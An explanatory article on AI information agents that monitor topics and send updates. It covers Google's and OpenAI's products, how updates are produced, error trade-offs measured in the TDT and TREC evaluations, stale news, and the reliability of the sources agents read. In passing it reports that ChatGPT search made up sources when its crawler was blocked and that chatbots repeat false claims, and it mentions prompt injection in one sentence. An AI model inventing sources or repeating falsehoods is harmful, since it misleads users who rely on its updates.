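# AI agents that monitor topics and send updates: errors, manipulation and oversight

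## What is an information agent, and how does it work?

An information agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that monitors sources for a user and sends written summaries without being asked each time. The user gives one instruction, such as "keep me updated on flight prices to Lisbon", and the agent keeps checking in the background until the user stops it. When it identifies a change as relevant, it sends an update, such as a notification, a message or a longer digest. Google opened such a service to its first users in June 2026, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched a broader one in September.

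An ordinary web search ends when it returns its results, and the user must decide whether to search again later. The Next Web, in *Google wants Search to work while you sleep*, called this kind of search reactive. An information agent keeps the request open, so it can report events that happen after the user makes it. Search Engine Journal, in *When A Search Query Becomes A Standing Instruction* (2026), called such a request a "standing instruction", which is not an official term at either Google or OpenAI. One drawback is that a user who receives no update has no search results to check and cannot tell whether nothing has happened or the agent has missed something.

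Google Alerts comes closer. Google launched it in 2003, according to Westfield's *How to use Google’s new information agents* (2026). The user enters a topic, picks how often to hear about it, and can narrow the alert by language, region and type of site. Google turns the topic into a regular search and sends an email "whenever we find matching search results", according to the help page quoted in Search Engine Journal. The email is a list of links, and the reader still has to open them and work out whether any matter.

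An information agent takes over that work. It judges whether a page is relevant to the user's particular request, then puts the content into its own words. Liz Reid, who heads Google Search, gave the example of a person tracking stocks against a specific set of parameters, which in her view no older tool could do. Agents help with such requests because a keyword cannot express "two bedrooms, ground floor, dogs allowed, under my budget". But an agent's judgement is harder to predict and check than a keyword match.

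### The products so far

OpenAI began in January 2025 by adding scheduled tasks to ChatGPT, which let users set a prompt to run later or at regular intervals. On 25 September 2025 it released Pulse as a preview for Pro subscribers on mobile phones (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, 2025). Pulse did research once a day, overnight, and showed the results in the morning as visual summaries. It chose topics mostly from the user's past chats, saved memories and feedback, and from Gmail and Google Calendar if the user had connected them. Users could also request a topic for the next day. Pulse was a borderline case under the definition given above, because the summaries arrived unasked, but most did not follow from a standing instruction, and a new set came every morning however little had happened.

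OpenAI has since retired Pulse, giving Pro users 14 days' notice and directing them to scheduled tasks for daily briefings. Its help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, gives two reasons, without figures for either. OpenAI had learned that proactive features work best when they are "personalized, action-oriented, and steerable by the user", and it had seen strong engagement with tasks once it placed them inside Pulse. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work in July 2026, it described scheduled tasks that could "monitor for changes" as well as run at set times, and a task that monitors for changes is effectively an information agent.

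Google announced its own version on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its annual developers' conference. The agents are part of AI Mode, the section of Google Search that answers in written prose. Google's *A new era for AI Search* describes agents that run around the clock, read blogs, news sites and social posts along with Google's live data on finance, shopping and sports, and "monitor for changes related to your specific question". The company planned to start with subscribers to its AI Pro and AI Ultra plans. On 12 June it opened the feature only to Ultra subscribers, who paid $99.99 or $199.99 a month, according to *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents* (Li, 2026).

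On 28 September, Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, announced that the feature was rolling out to everyone worldwide through the Google app (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Rolls Out Monitoring Capabilities In AI Mode To All*). Google counts more than a billion monthly users of AI Mode, so the potential audience is far larger than that of the Ultra plan. Stein called the feature "info monitoring capabilities" instead of "agents", though the function is the same. Search Engine Journal's *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Info Monitoring To All Users Globally* also notes that Search will now suggest monitoring tasks while people search. Some users will therefore set up monitoring that they had not thought of themselves.

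OpenAI launched dots a day later, on 29 September. A dot is an always-on agent inside ChatGPT with its own browser and cloud computer, a machine in a data centre that is separate from the user's. At launch, it could connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. Only Pro and Business Premium subscribers had access at first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that dots need a lot of computing power and that a limited start would show how people used them. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, where regulatory approvals had delayed the launch.

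Besides monitoring, a dot can do other jobs, such as drafting documents or fixing software. Its monitoring overlaps with Google's feature, since both companies give the example of watching for apartments that fit a user's requirements. Other firms also sell always-on agents, including Meta with Muse, and Google runs two related services. Daily Brief, listed in Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), prepares an overnight digest from a person's inbox, calendar and tasks. Gemini Spark is a general-purpose agent that, according to Li, runs checks every 15 minutes.

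| Service | What sets off an update | What it reads | Delivery | Can it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Alerts (2003) | A new matching search result, at a frequency the user picks | Google's search results | Email with links | No |
| ChatGPT Pulse (2025, now retired) | Fixed schedule, once a day | Past chats, memory, news; Gmail and Calendar if connected | Summary cards each morning | No, it researches and suggests |
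| ChatGPT scheduled tasks (2025) | A schedule or a detected change | Past chats and emails, in OpenAI's briefing example | Notification or daily digest | OpenAI describes briefings, reminders and monitoring |
| Google's information agents (2026) | A detected change | The open web, plus Google's finance, shopping and sports data | Notification in the Google app | Google announced an "ability to take action" but gave no details |
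| OpenAI's dots (2026) | A schedule, a supported event or the dot's own timing | Connected accounts; websites too, for assigned tasks | ChatGPT, Slack and, for some users, text message | Yes, within the user's permissions |

The column on reading matters most for what can go wrong. Google's agents read pages that anyone can publish. A dot with no assigned task does what OpenAI calls proactive research, in which it reads only the accounts its owner has connected and cannot operate a browser. A user who wants a dot to watch a website has to assign that as a task. OpenAI also warns in its help pages, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, that linking Slack, the workplace chat service, "alone doesn't create a monitoring task".

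### Language models and retrieval

An information agent relies mainly on two technologies. The first is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow others, and that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Google tells website owners that generative models predict likely word sequences and do not retrieve facts, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Wants AI Content Fact-Checked, Gemini UTM Tags* (2026). A model on its own also has no information about anything that happened after its training ended, so it could write a fluent but entirely false paragraph about a product recall issued yesterday.

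Retrieval supplies information the model lacks. Before the model writes, other software finds documents relevant to the question and adds their text to the model's input. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google's system breaks a single question into many related searches and then writes one response with supporting links. Retrieval makes the answer current and gives the reader sources to check it against. But it doesn't change how the model produces sentences, so the model can still misstate what a page says, even when the right page is in its input.

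An information agent repeats this process for the same request. Unlike a system that answers only once, it needs a record of what it found last time and a rule for deciding which findings to send as updates.

### From instruction to update

Suppose a parent owns a car seat called the Tarrowby T2 (both the seat and its maker are invented) and wants to hear of any recall. The parent opens AI Mode and types "keep me updated on any recall of the Tarrowby T2". This uses one of the two phrases that, according to Li, create an agent; the other is "alert me when". Stein's examples in September all concerned local events, restaurants or shopping, where a bad update leads to a wasted trip. The parent is making the same kind of request, but a bad update about a recall could have more serious consequences.

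The companies document the first and last steps of what happens next better than the middle ones. According to a Google post described by gihyo.jp (2026), a Japanese technology site, the agent breaks the question down, makes a plan, decides what would count as a change and which tools it needs, and sends an update with links. Search Engine Journal reviewed the Google and OpenAI pages on these products and found no step-by-step account of how an update is produced, and nothing on when the system fetches, evaluates or selects a page. The middle steps below are therefore partly inferred from how retrieval systems generally work.

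The agent first interprets the standing instruction. Google documents this step and shows some of it to the user. In its September demonstration, someone asked to hear about weekend pop-ups, and AI Mode replied with a list of what it would monitor, including flea markets, stoop sales and block parties. The parent might see a similar list of official recalls, harness defects and warnings from the maker. OpenAI leaves more of this to users, advising them to specify what to check, when to check it, which changes deserve a notification and where to send it. The agent may interpret the instruction differently from how the user meant it, for instance by leaving out a "safety notice" because the maker avoided the word "recall".

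The agent then needs search queries. AI Mode splits an ordinary question into many searches, and monitoring probably works the same way, though Google has not said so explicitly. For the car seat, the queries might be "Tarrowby T2 recall", "Tarrowby buckle defect" and "child seat recalls this month". They fail if the safety regulator lists the seat only under a model number that none of them contains.

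The agent next selects and retrieves pages. Google names the categories of sources its agent covers, and in September it added forums and its Shopping Graph, a data set of more than 60 billion products. It has not explained how the agent picks sources within those categories. A regulator's recall notice and a parenting blog are both on the open web, for example, and Google's announcements don't indicate that the agent would prefer the notice. A dot with the same assignment would use its cloud browser, but OpenAI acknowledges that some websites block such browsers or ask for extra verification. If the regulator's site did so, the dot would have to rely on second-hand reports. A retrieved page may also contain hidden text that the system mistakes for a command, an attack known as prompt injection.

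A dot might also find the news without a web search. If the parent had registered the seat with Tarrowby and connected an email account, proactive research could turn up the maker's recall letter in the inbox.

After loading the pages, the agent has to compare them with the information it already had. OpenAI says monitoring tasks can "use information from previous runs". Google promises to look for changes, which implies some stored record, but it has not described one. Imagine that Tarrowby recalled an early batch of the T2 in 2024 and that a blog reposts the story this week under a fresh date. An agent with a good record recognizes that the recall is old and sends nothing. An agent without one sends the parent the old recall as if it were new.

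A new finding still has to be relevant. The Indian Express' *Google AI Mode rolls out Search agents that track the web* (2026) reports Google's claim that its agents, unlike tools that check at fixed intervals, use reasoning to decide what is relevant and when to deliver it. Google has published no criteria for these decisions. Suppose the new recall covers T2 seats made between March and August 2025, but the parent never mentioned when theirs was made. The sensible course is to send the update and ask the parent to check the label. An agent that guesses may send a false alarm about a different Tarrowby seat, or it may rule out the parent's seat on thin evidence and miss a recall that applies.

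The language model writes the update only at this point. Google calls the result "synthesized", meaning that the model combines several pages into one text. A summary of the recall should give the affected dates, the defect and what the owner should do. The model may write something that the notice does not support, such as "stop using the seat immediately" when the maker had asked owners to keep using it until a replacement buckle arrived. The parent can catch the error if the update links to the notice. Google promised links in May and June. Stein's September post does not mention them, but that may be only because the post was shorter.

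Delivery is the easiest step for outsiders to observe. Google's updates arrive through the Google app. Android Authority's *Google's AI Mode can now keep track of information for you* (2026) describes the company's sneaker demonstration, in which the user got one notification when the basketball player A'ja Wilson announced a new shoe and another when it went on sale. Likewise, the parent could expect a second update once replacement buckles were available. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands AI Mode With Information Agents* quotes Stein as saying in June that updates would come "the moment new info is available", but an agent can report new information only after reading the page, and Google has not said how often its agents check. Even a prompt and accurate update doesn't help if the parent dismisses the notification without reading it.

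The last step, taking action, is optional. Google wrote in May of an update "with the ability to take action", without specifying which actions or whether the user would have to approve them, and Stein left the phrase out in September. OpenAI has been much more explicit. A dot's unprompted research is read-only, and the user approves every purchase. A dot could find Tarrowby's replacement form, fill in the parent's address and the seat's serial number, and wait for consent before submitting it. Taking action can pass an earlier mistake on to someone else. If the dot copied the wrong serial number from an old receipt, the maker may answer that the seat is not affected, and the parent will have no obvious reason to doubt it.

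## How does the agent decide what is new and worth sending?

Each time an information agent finishes a round of reading, it either sends an update or stays silent, and both choices can be wrong. A false alarm is an update sent when nothing relevant and new has happened. A miss is a relevant new development that the user gets no update about. The parent in the car-seat example can open a false alarm, read the notice and dismiss it, but after a miss the parent has no update to open.

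Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other. Suppose the agent scores every page for how likely it is to report something relevant and new, and sends an update when the score passes a threshold. A regulator's recall notice might score 0.95, a forum post about a sticking buckle 0.6, and a review that mentions recalls in passing 0.4. With the threshold at 0.5, the parent hears about the buckle, which could be the first sign of a defect or one owner's bad luck. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes that alert, along with any real early warning with a similar score. Reducing both errors at once requires better scores. An agent that judges relevance by reasoning still needs some kind of threshold. Google's launch announcements gave no rate for either error.

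### Putting a price on each error

Researchers measured this trade-off long before today's language models. Topic Detection and Tracking (TDT) was a research programme on organizing a constant stream of news stories by the events they discuss. The US defence research agency DARPA sponsored it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran yearly tests from 1998, according to Allan, Harding and colleagues in *Taking Topic Detection From Evaluation to Practice*. One of its tasks, tracking, resembled a standing instruction. A system received a few stories about an event and then had to mark every later story as on or off that topic.

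NIST reduced the results to a single number, the detection cost. Fiscus, Doddington and colleagues (1999), in *NIST's 1998 Topic Detection and Tracking Evaluation (TDT2)*, define it as follows:

C_det = C_miss × P_miss × P_target + C_fa × P_fa × (1 − P_target)

P_miss is the share of on-topic stories that the system fails to flag, and P_fa is the share of off-topic stories that it flags by mistake. P_target is the probability that a story is on topic, before the system has looked at it. C_miss and C_fa are the penalties that the evaluators assign to one miss and one false alarm. The left half of the sum is therefore the average penalty per story from misses, and the right half is the average penalty per story from false alarms.

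In 1998 NIST gave missed stories and false alarms a weight of 1 each and set P_target, the assumed share of stories that are on topic, at 0.02, or one in 50. The best of eight trackers, from BBN Technologies, missed 14% of the on-topic stories and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the others, for a weighted error score of 0.0056 (lower is better). The weakest scored 0.0445, which was worse than the 0.02 a program would have scored by never flagging anything.

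Later rounds weighted a miss at 10 and a false alarm at 1. NIST also divided each system's weighted error by that of the better of two trivial strategies, always answering yes or always answering no, so a score of 1.0 means that a system does no better than that strategy. Allan, Harding and colleagues put the score of the best systems for sorting stories into topics at about 0.3, with 28% misses and 0.3% false alarms in a typical case. The weighted error in that case is 10 × 0.28 × 0.02 plus 1 × 0.003 × 0.98, or about 0.059, and misses account for about 95% of it. Dividing by 0.2, the weighted error of always answering no, gives about 0.3.

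The threshold matters separately from the quality of the scores. In the 1998 test, the University of Pennsylvania's tracker separated stories better than BBN's in some regions of the trade-off, but BBN had picked a better threshold and came out ahead. An information agent that scores items well could likewise serve a user badly if its maker set the threshold for people with different priorities. The trackers also needed examples, and in the three systems that Fiscus and colleagues compared, four sample stories gave results 38% better on average than one. An information agent often starts from a single sentence, although its language model has general knowledge of what a recall is, which the 1998 trackers lacked.

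### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

One on-topic story in 50 is a high rate for a narrow subject. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 pages a day, and two of them report real developments. It detects 95% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the other 998. On an average day, it sends 1.9 true updates and about 10 false ones. The agent classifies 99% of the pages correctly, but only 16% of its updates are right.

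Detecting every real development would raise the share of correct updates only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 66%. The example assumes that every flagged page becomes its own update, so an agent that groups pages about the same story, or searches more narrowly, would send fewer false updates.

A recall of one particular car seat is far rarer. If only one page in 100 days reports a real recall, the same agent sends roughly 1,000 false alarms for each true update, too many for anyone to keep it running. The maker could set a much stricter threshold, but that raises the chance of missing the one recall the parent wanted to hear about.

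Detection cost can be used to judge when such an agent is better than no agent. With two real pages in 1,000, P_target is 0.002. If the user minds a miss exactly as much as a false alarm, the agent in the example has a detection cost of 0.0101 per page, compared with 0.002 for an agent that never sends anything. If a miss is ten times as bad, the figures are 0.011 and 0.02. They are equal when a miss is about 5.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone waiting for a sneaker release may not accept five false alarms for each real update, whereas a parent worried about a faulty harness would probably accept many more, so one threshold can't suit both.

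### Recognizing the first report of an event

A page can be relevant and still contain nothing new. TDT tested novelty separately with first story detection, in which a system had to recognize the first report of an event. *Detections, Bounds, and Timelines*, by Allan, Lavrenko and colleagues, describes the University of Massachusetts system for the third round of TDT. The system turned each story into a list of weighted words, compared that list with every earlier story, and declared the story new if its closest match had a similarity below 0.21. It scored 0.81 on the scale where a system that does no work scores 1.0.

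An agent can detect new stories by tracking every known topic and treating a story as new when it matches none of them. This would work if the tracking were perfect, but each extra topic adds another chance of a wrong match. Suppose a tracker wrongly matches 0.2% of unrelated stories to any given topic, and it follows 300 topics. If those errors are independent, a story that is really new has a 45% chance of matching at least one topic, in which case the agent will treat it as old. The tracker can also fail to connect a follow-up story to its event, which makes the follow-up look like a first report.

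In *First Story Detection In TDT Is Hard* (2000), the Massachusetts researchers Allan, Lavrenko and Jin considered a system acceptable for many uses if it missed fewer than 10% of first stories with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Tracking would have had to improve 20-fold to reach that level, and they saw "little reason to believe" that it ever would. Accuracy had not improved significantly by the time the Topic Detection and Tracking (TDT) workshops ended in 2004.

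That pessimism applied to systems built on tracking, and the Massachusetts team did not claim that the problem was unsolvable. A language model can recognize that "harness safety notice" and "buckle recall" may describe the same event, even though the phrases share no words. An information agent also has a narrower job, since it compares a page with earlier findings on one topic instead of with all the news. Both are reasons to expect better results now, though the old error rates can't be used to estimate how much better.

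Good test scores did not guarantee good results on live news either, as Allan and colleagues found when they put their system from the evaluation into practical use. In one case, it was part of a tool for intelligence analysts that handled 2,000 to 3,000 stories a day. The system added a story to a group if it closely matched any single story already there. A weather report or a list of sports results could therefore link two unrelated events, and such links accumulated until some groups held close to 1,000 nearly random stories. An information agent that grouped stories this way would treat a new event in such a group as old news.

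Raising the threshold only broke up the useful groups. The team ended up comparing each story with the average of a group, which did substantially worse in the official evaluation but better on the live stream. They also tried making it harder to add stories to older topics, because coverage usually fades with time, but the exceptions were too common for the rule to work. Product recalls could easily be exceptions, because a product can go years without one.

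### Systems that lost to silence

The next tests, at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), came closer to what information agents do. TREC is a series of NIST evaluations in which research groups run their systems on a shared task, called a track. *HLTCOE at TREC 2013* (Xu and McNamee, 2013) describes the Temporal Summarization track, which began in 2013 with a simulated stream of over 1 billion documents. Systems had to pick out sentences that were relevant to a breaking story and contained new and important content.

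*TREC 2015 Temporal Summarization Track Overview* (Aslam, Diaz and colleagues, 2015) describes the track's final edition, which covered 20 events such as the Savar building collapse and the India blackouts of 2012. Assessors used Wikipedia to list the essential facts about each event (60 for Savar) and dated each fact by the page's edit history. A matching update kept its full value if it arrived when the fact appeared on Wikipedia. Its value fell to half after six hours and approached zero with longer delays, while an early update could be worth up to double. The multiplier was 1 − (2/π) × arctan(delay ÷ 6 hours).

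Few systems were both selective and thorough. On the most popular version of the task, the University of Waterloo's most selective entry scored 0.29 for relevance and novelty and 0.26 for coverage of the essential facts. An entry from the team BJUT scored 0.04 for relevance and novelty and 0.62 for coverage. Aslam and colleagues concluded that precision was harder to achieve than coverage. The same trade-off appeared when the organizers provided only documents with some relevant content, so removing off-topic pages did not solve the problem of choosing which sentences to send.

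In 2016 the track merged with another on short social media posts and became Real-Time Summarization. *Overview of the TREC 2016 Real-Time Summarization Track* (Lin, Roegiest and colleagues, 2016) describes a live test that ran from 2 to 11 August. Systems monitored a sample of about 1% of public tweets and sent notifications about topics that users had described in advance. They could send at most ten tweets per topic per day, a limit the organizers called a "crude attempt to model user fatigue". Assessors gave a highly relevant tweet 1 point, a relevant one 0.5 and anything else 0. A tweet that repeated information the system had already sent also earned 0. The day's score was the average across all tweets sent, so useless notifications lowered it.

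On a "silent day", when a topic had no relevant tweets, the main scoring rule gave a system a perfect 1 for sending nothing and 0 for sending anything. The organizers calculated that a system that never sent a notification would have scored 0.2339, and only 16 of the 41 entries beat that. The best entry, which involved some human preparation before the test began, scored 0.2698. At the bottom, an entry that sent 3,885 notifications scored 0.0113.

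*The Effects of Latency Penalties in Evaluating Push Notification Systems* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2016) reports that most systems in the 2015 test also failed to beat the do-nothing score, which was 0.2471.

The do-nothing score is just the share of silent days, so it is easy to read too much into that result. In 2016, 131 of the 560 combinations of 56 topics and 10 days were silent. The scoring rule can also change the ranking substantially. When silence earned nothing, a University of Delaware entry that had sent 2,236 notifications ranked first, up from 36th under the main rule. Tan and colleagues thought both rules defensible. A user with many topics doesn't want a flood of notifications, but can't know that a day was silent and so has no reason to credit the system for it. They had no user studies to show which rule was better.

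Poor results on a third measure are harder to dismiss. This measure awarded points for relevant tweets and subtracted a penalty for each irrelevant one, so a system that sent nothing would score zero. All 41 entries scored below zero, even when the organizers weighted a point of gain about twice as heavily as an irrelevant tweet. People who received the tweets on their phones rated them somewhat more favorably, judging 57% of the best entry's rated tweets to be relevant and new, against 33% for a simplified version of the previous year's best automatic system.

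The scoring rule that rewards silence does not work for rare events. If a car seat has one recall in a year, an agent that never sends anything scores above 0.99 even though it misses the recall. A useful test of information agents would therefore have to report misses separately instead of including them in a daily average.

The TREC measures also had faults in how they scored delay. In 2015, a relevant tweet lost 1% of its value for each minute of delay and was worth nothing after 100 minutes, figures that the organizers had picked without evidence about users. They also measured delay from when each tweet was posted rather than from when the news first appeared. A system that sent the first tweet about an event two hours after it was posted got no credit, while a system that instantly sent a repeat posted an hour after the first tweet got full credit. In 2016, the organizers reported delay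 separately and measured it from the first tweet with the same information.

The track continued in 2017 and 2018 with much the same aim (Lin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2017, *Overview of the TREC 2017 Real-Time Summarization Track*; Sequiera, Tan and Lin, 2018, *Overview of the TREC 2018 Real-Time Summarization Track*). Hubert, Moreno and colleagues found further weaknesses in the 2016 and 2017 measures and deliberately exploited them in their official 2017 entry, which scored well. Rankings from these tracks are therefore weak evidence about which system would serve a user best.

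Li saw immediacy as the main advantage, on paper, of Google's information agents over the Gemini app's scheduled actions, which run at most once a day. In an older test, Lin and colleagues found that slower systems did not produce better notifications. Daily digests did not generally beat immediate alerts either, even though they could draw on a full day of tweets. But the assessors scored relevance and novelty, not accuracy, so the test could not show whether waiting a few hours for more evidence would have kept false first reports from reaching the user.

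All these systems are a decade old, and they read tweets or news text without the language models that information agents use. A modern agent would probably judge relevance much better, but the base-rate arithmetic still applies, because it depends only on the agent's error rates and how rare the event is.

### How old information passes for new

A stale item is old information that the agent presents as new. The TREC organizers had a workable test for repetition, which counted a later tweet as redundant unless it added substantive information that an earlier one lacked. The test compares content, so a new date on an old story makes no difference.

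On its first run, an information agent has no earlier findings to compare with. If the parent sets up monitoring today, the first search may return the 2024 recall. The agent should send it with its original date, since it could still be useful, particularly if the parent bought the seat second-hand. It becomes a stale item if the update says that Tarrowby "has recalled" the seat without giving the date.

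Finding the right date is often difficult. A single web page may involve the dates of the event, publication and last edit, as well as the time when a crawler, the software that collects pages for a search engine, copied it. The documents in the 2015 Temporal Summarization test carried only the crawl time. Assessors dated the facts from Wikipedia's edit history, which Aslam and colleagues warned was prone to error because a system could report a fact before Wikipedia did. The assessors worked after the events with the complete record, whereas an agent has to date a page when it finds it. If the page shows no date, the agent may use the time it found the page. An old post can also look new if a blog updates its date line after fixing a typo. In 2008, United Airlines' shares collapsed after an old report of its bankruptcy resurfaced as if it were current.

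Republishing makes the problem worse because an article copied to another site gets a new address and often a new date and headline. Words such as "yesterday" or "last week" stay in the text and now refer to the wrong time. An agent can catch a near-identical copy by comparing the text, but a rewritten version is harder to match with the original. If ten sites rewrite the story of the 2024 recall in the same week, an agent could also mistake the burst of pages for a new event.

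The language model's own knowledge can also be out of date. If its training ended before Tarrowby announced a recall in August 2025, the model may mistake a page about that recall for breaking news a year later. It can also repeat a fact from training that has since changed, such as an instruction to return the whole seat when the current remedy is a replacement buckle. If the agent retrieves both the old notice and the new one, the model may merge them into a single recall with the dates of one and the remedy of the other.

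Developers can reduce these errors by giving the model today's date and the date of each page, and by having it record when an event happened separately from when a page appeared. This depends on the pages being dated accurately. A stricter filter against repeats can also miss real updates. If Tarrowby extended its recall from seats made between March and August 2025 to those made in September, the new notice might differ from the old one by a single word. A filter strict enough to block every repost could block that notice too, and a parent with a September seat would not be alerted.

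## How reliable are the sources the agent reads?

An update can be new, relevant and correctly dated but still false because its source was wrong. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as when a blogger misreads a recall notice or a newspaper prints a rumour in good faith. How often such mistakes reach the user depends on which pages the agent finds and which it relies on.

### How a page reaches the agent

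A search engine's crawlers follow links and copy the pages they find into an index, a database that the engine searches instead of the live web. A page that no crawler has copied can't appear in the results, even if it's important. Ranking software orders the matching pages, and the language model usually reads only some of those near the top.

Ranking generally combines relevance to the query, freshness, and authority, an estimate of a site's dependability based on signals such as links from other sites. Freshness matters a lot in monitoring because the user has asked about changes, but it often conflicts with authority. Suppose a buckle on a Tarrowby seat fails on a Monday. The owner posts about it that evening, and on Tuesday a parenting blog repeats the post under a headline containing the word "recall". The blog now has the freshest page on the subject and the only one that contains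 the parent's search term. The safety regulator's site has far more authority, but it has no page to rank until three weeks later, when it publishes a notice covering one batch.

First reports are usually the least checked because their writers have had the least time. An agent could wait for a second source before sending an update, or send the report at once and label it unconfirmed. Google has not said which of these its agents do. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on search advertising, notes that Google has also not specified how much weight its agents give to blogs, news sites and social posts.

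### Which sites AI search cites

The closest evidence comes from chatbots that search the web and from AI Overviews, the written summaries above Google's ordinary results. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of 55,393 queries in which nearly 30% of the sites cited by AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. Another audit, of 11,500 queries, compared the sources given by Google Search, AI Overviews and Google's chatbot Gemini. Their average Jaccard similarity, the share of all distinct sources in two lists that appear in both, was below 0.2. For comparison, two lists of ten sites with three in common contain 17 distinct sites and score 3 ÷ 17, or about 0.18.

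*Answer Bubbles* (2026) found a closer match because it pooled the queries and compared the 100 sites each system used most. Ordinary Google results shared 68% of these sites with AI Overviews but only 25% with OpenAI's search system. Two systems can therefore use many of the same large sites overall and still use different ones for a particular question. A parent using a dot and a parent using Google's agent could easily get different news about the same car seat.

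The sources AI search uses differ from those in ordinary search results, but they aren't necessarily worse. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Gemini and AI Overviews drew on more obscure sites than ordinary search did, but were not significantly more likely to use inherently bad ones, such as sites with security threats. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) suggests that the gap in popularity is small. About 23% of the sites cited in AI Overviews were missing from a list of the million most popular domains, compared with 21% of those in ordinary results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* also found that AI search was significantly less likely to cite government and educational institutions. This is more worrying for the parent, because a regulator's notice is the best evidence of which seats a recall covers.

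For questions about products, AI search seems to rely more on reviewers and publishers than on manufacturers or social media. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) found that 92.1% of the sources AI search used for consumer electronics in the United States were third-party sites, and almost none were social posts. Google's ordinary results were 32.9% company sites and 15.4% social media. Relying on third-party sites filters out a lot of rumour and advertising, but it could also exclude a manufacturer's own safety page. Google's agents may behave differently, since Google lists social posts among their sources.

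A weak source can also look like a strong one. In 2026, NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites, audited 168 answers about US elections from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The audit covered an average of 24 answers per chatbot on a single subject, so the rate may be very different for other news. In a larger test, Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare and foreign affairs. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that all four routinely relied on foreign state-owned media.

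Some sources are written by AI. NewsGuard had identified 966 AI-generated news sites in 16 languages, with generic names such as "iBusiness Day", according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. Such sites are common, but the count doesn't measure how often AI search cites them. If an agent uses one, it may be summarizing a summary, and the update will link to a page that no reporter wrote.

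### When good sites block AI crawlers

Publishers can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in robots.txt, a small file on their site, but compliance is voluntary. If reputable sites exclude AI crawlers more often than unreliable sites do, the pages left for an agent to read become less reliable on average, even if nobody publishes anything new.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined whether 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by the rating organization Media Bias/Fact Check, had rules against 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In archived copies, the share of reputable sites with such a rule rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the share of misinformation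 sites rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

The 60% figure overstates the effect on any one agent, because it counts every site that bars at least one of the 63 crawlers. A better guide for ChatGPT is how many sites barred ChatGPT-User, the name it uses when it fetches pages for its users. Among reputable sites, 45% did, compared with fewer than 5% of misinformation sites. Suppose 100 reputable sites and 20 unreliable ones cover a subject. If 45% of the reputable sites and 5% of the unreliable ones bar the agent, it can still read 55 reputable sites and 19 unreliable ones, so the unreliable share rises from 17% to 26%.

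Google's information agents are probably blocked from fewer news sites than competitors' agents are, because they are part of Search. Google collects pages for Search with a crawler called Googlebot, and a publisher that blocked it would risk losing its visitors from Google. About 44% of the reputable sites barred Google-Extended, but that is a separate setting that concerns Gemini.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured the sites' rules for crawlers but did not check whether crawlers obeyed them or which pages AI systems cited. Ranking that favors the remaining reputable sites could make up for part of the loss. Some sites also refuse to send their pages to AI crawlers, and the two groups differed less in this. About 25% of each appeared to refuse requests from ClaudeBot, a crawler run by the AI company Anthropic.

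An agent that can't open the best report may still find a site that has rewritten it. The parent would then get a blog's version of a newspaper investigation, including any mistakes the blogger added. Worse, in an early test, ChatGPT search often made up a source when publishers had blocked its crawler, instead of reporting that it had no answer, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT search can't find the real news*.

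### How often chatbots repeat false claims

NewsGuard began auditing chatbots in 2024. Each round uses ten false claims and three prompts per claim, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*. One prompt asks about the claim neutrally, one assumes it is true, and one is designed to elicit misinformation. Analysts mark each chatbot's 30 answers as debunks, non-responses or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim with only a note of caution counts as misinformation.

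Ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blamed web search, because chatbots that used to say their information ended at a certain date had started answering from whatever they found online.

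But the chatbots also answered correctly more often, debunking the claim 51% of the time in August 2024 and 65% of the time a year later. By then they had stopped declining to answer, and some of the answers they gave instead were right. An information agent can still decline, by sending nothing when its sources are weak.

The other rounds also make the doubling look less like a steady trend. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* gives the counts for the first edition. The summer 2025 figures come from Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

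| Round | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28% for a later round, in January 2026. With ten claims per round, a single claim that every chatbot gets wrong on every prompt adds ten percentage points. One or two difficult claims could therefore explain most of the jump between July and August 2025. The audits also did not compare the same chatbot with web search on and off, so they can't separate the effect of search from the effect of changes in the models or the claims.

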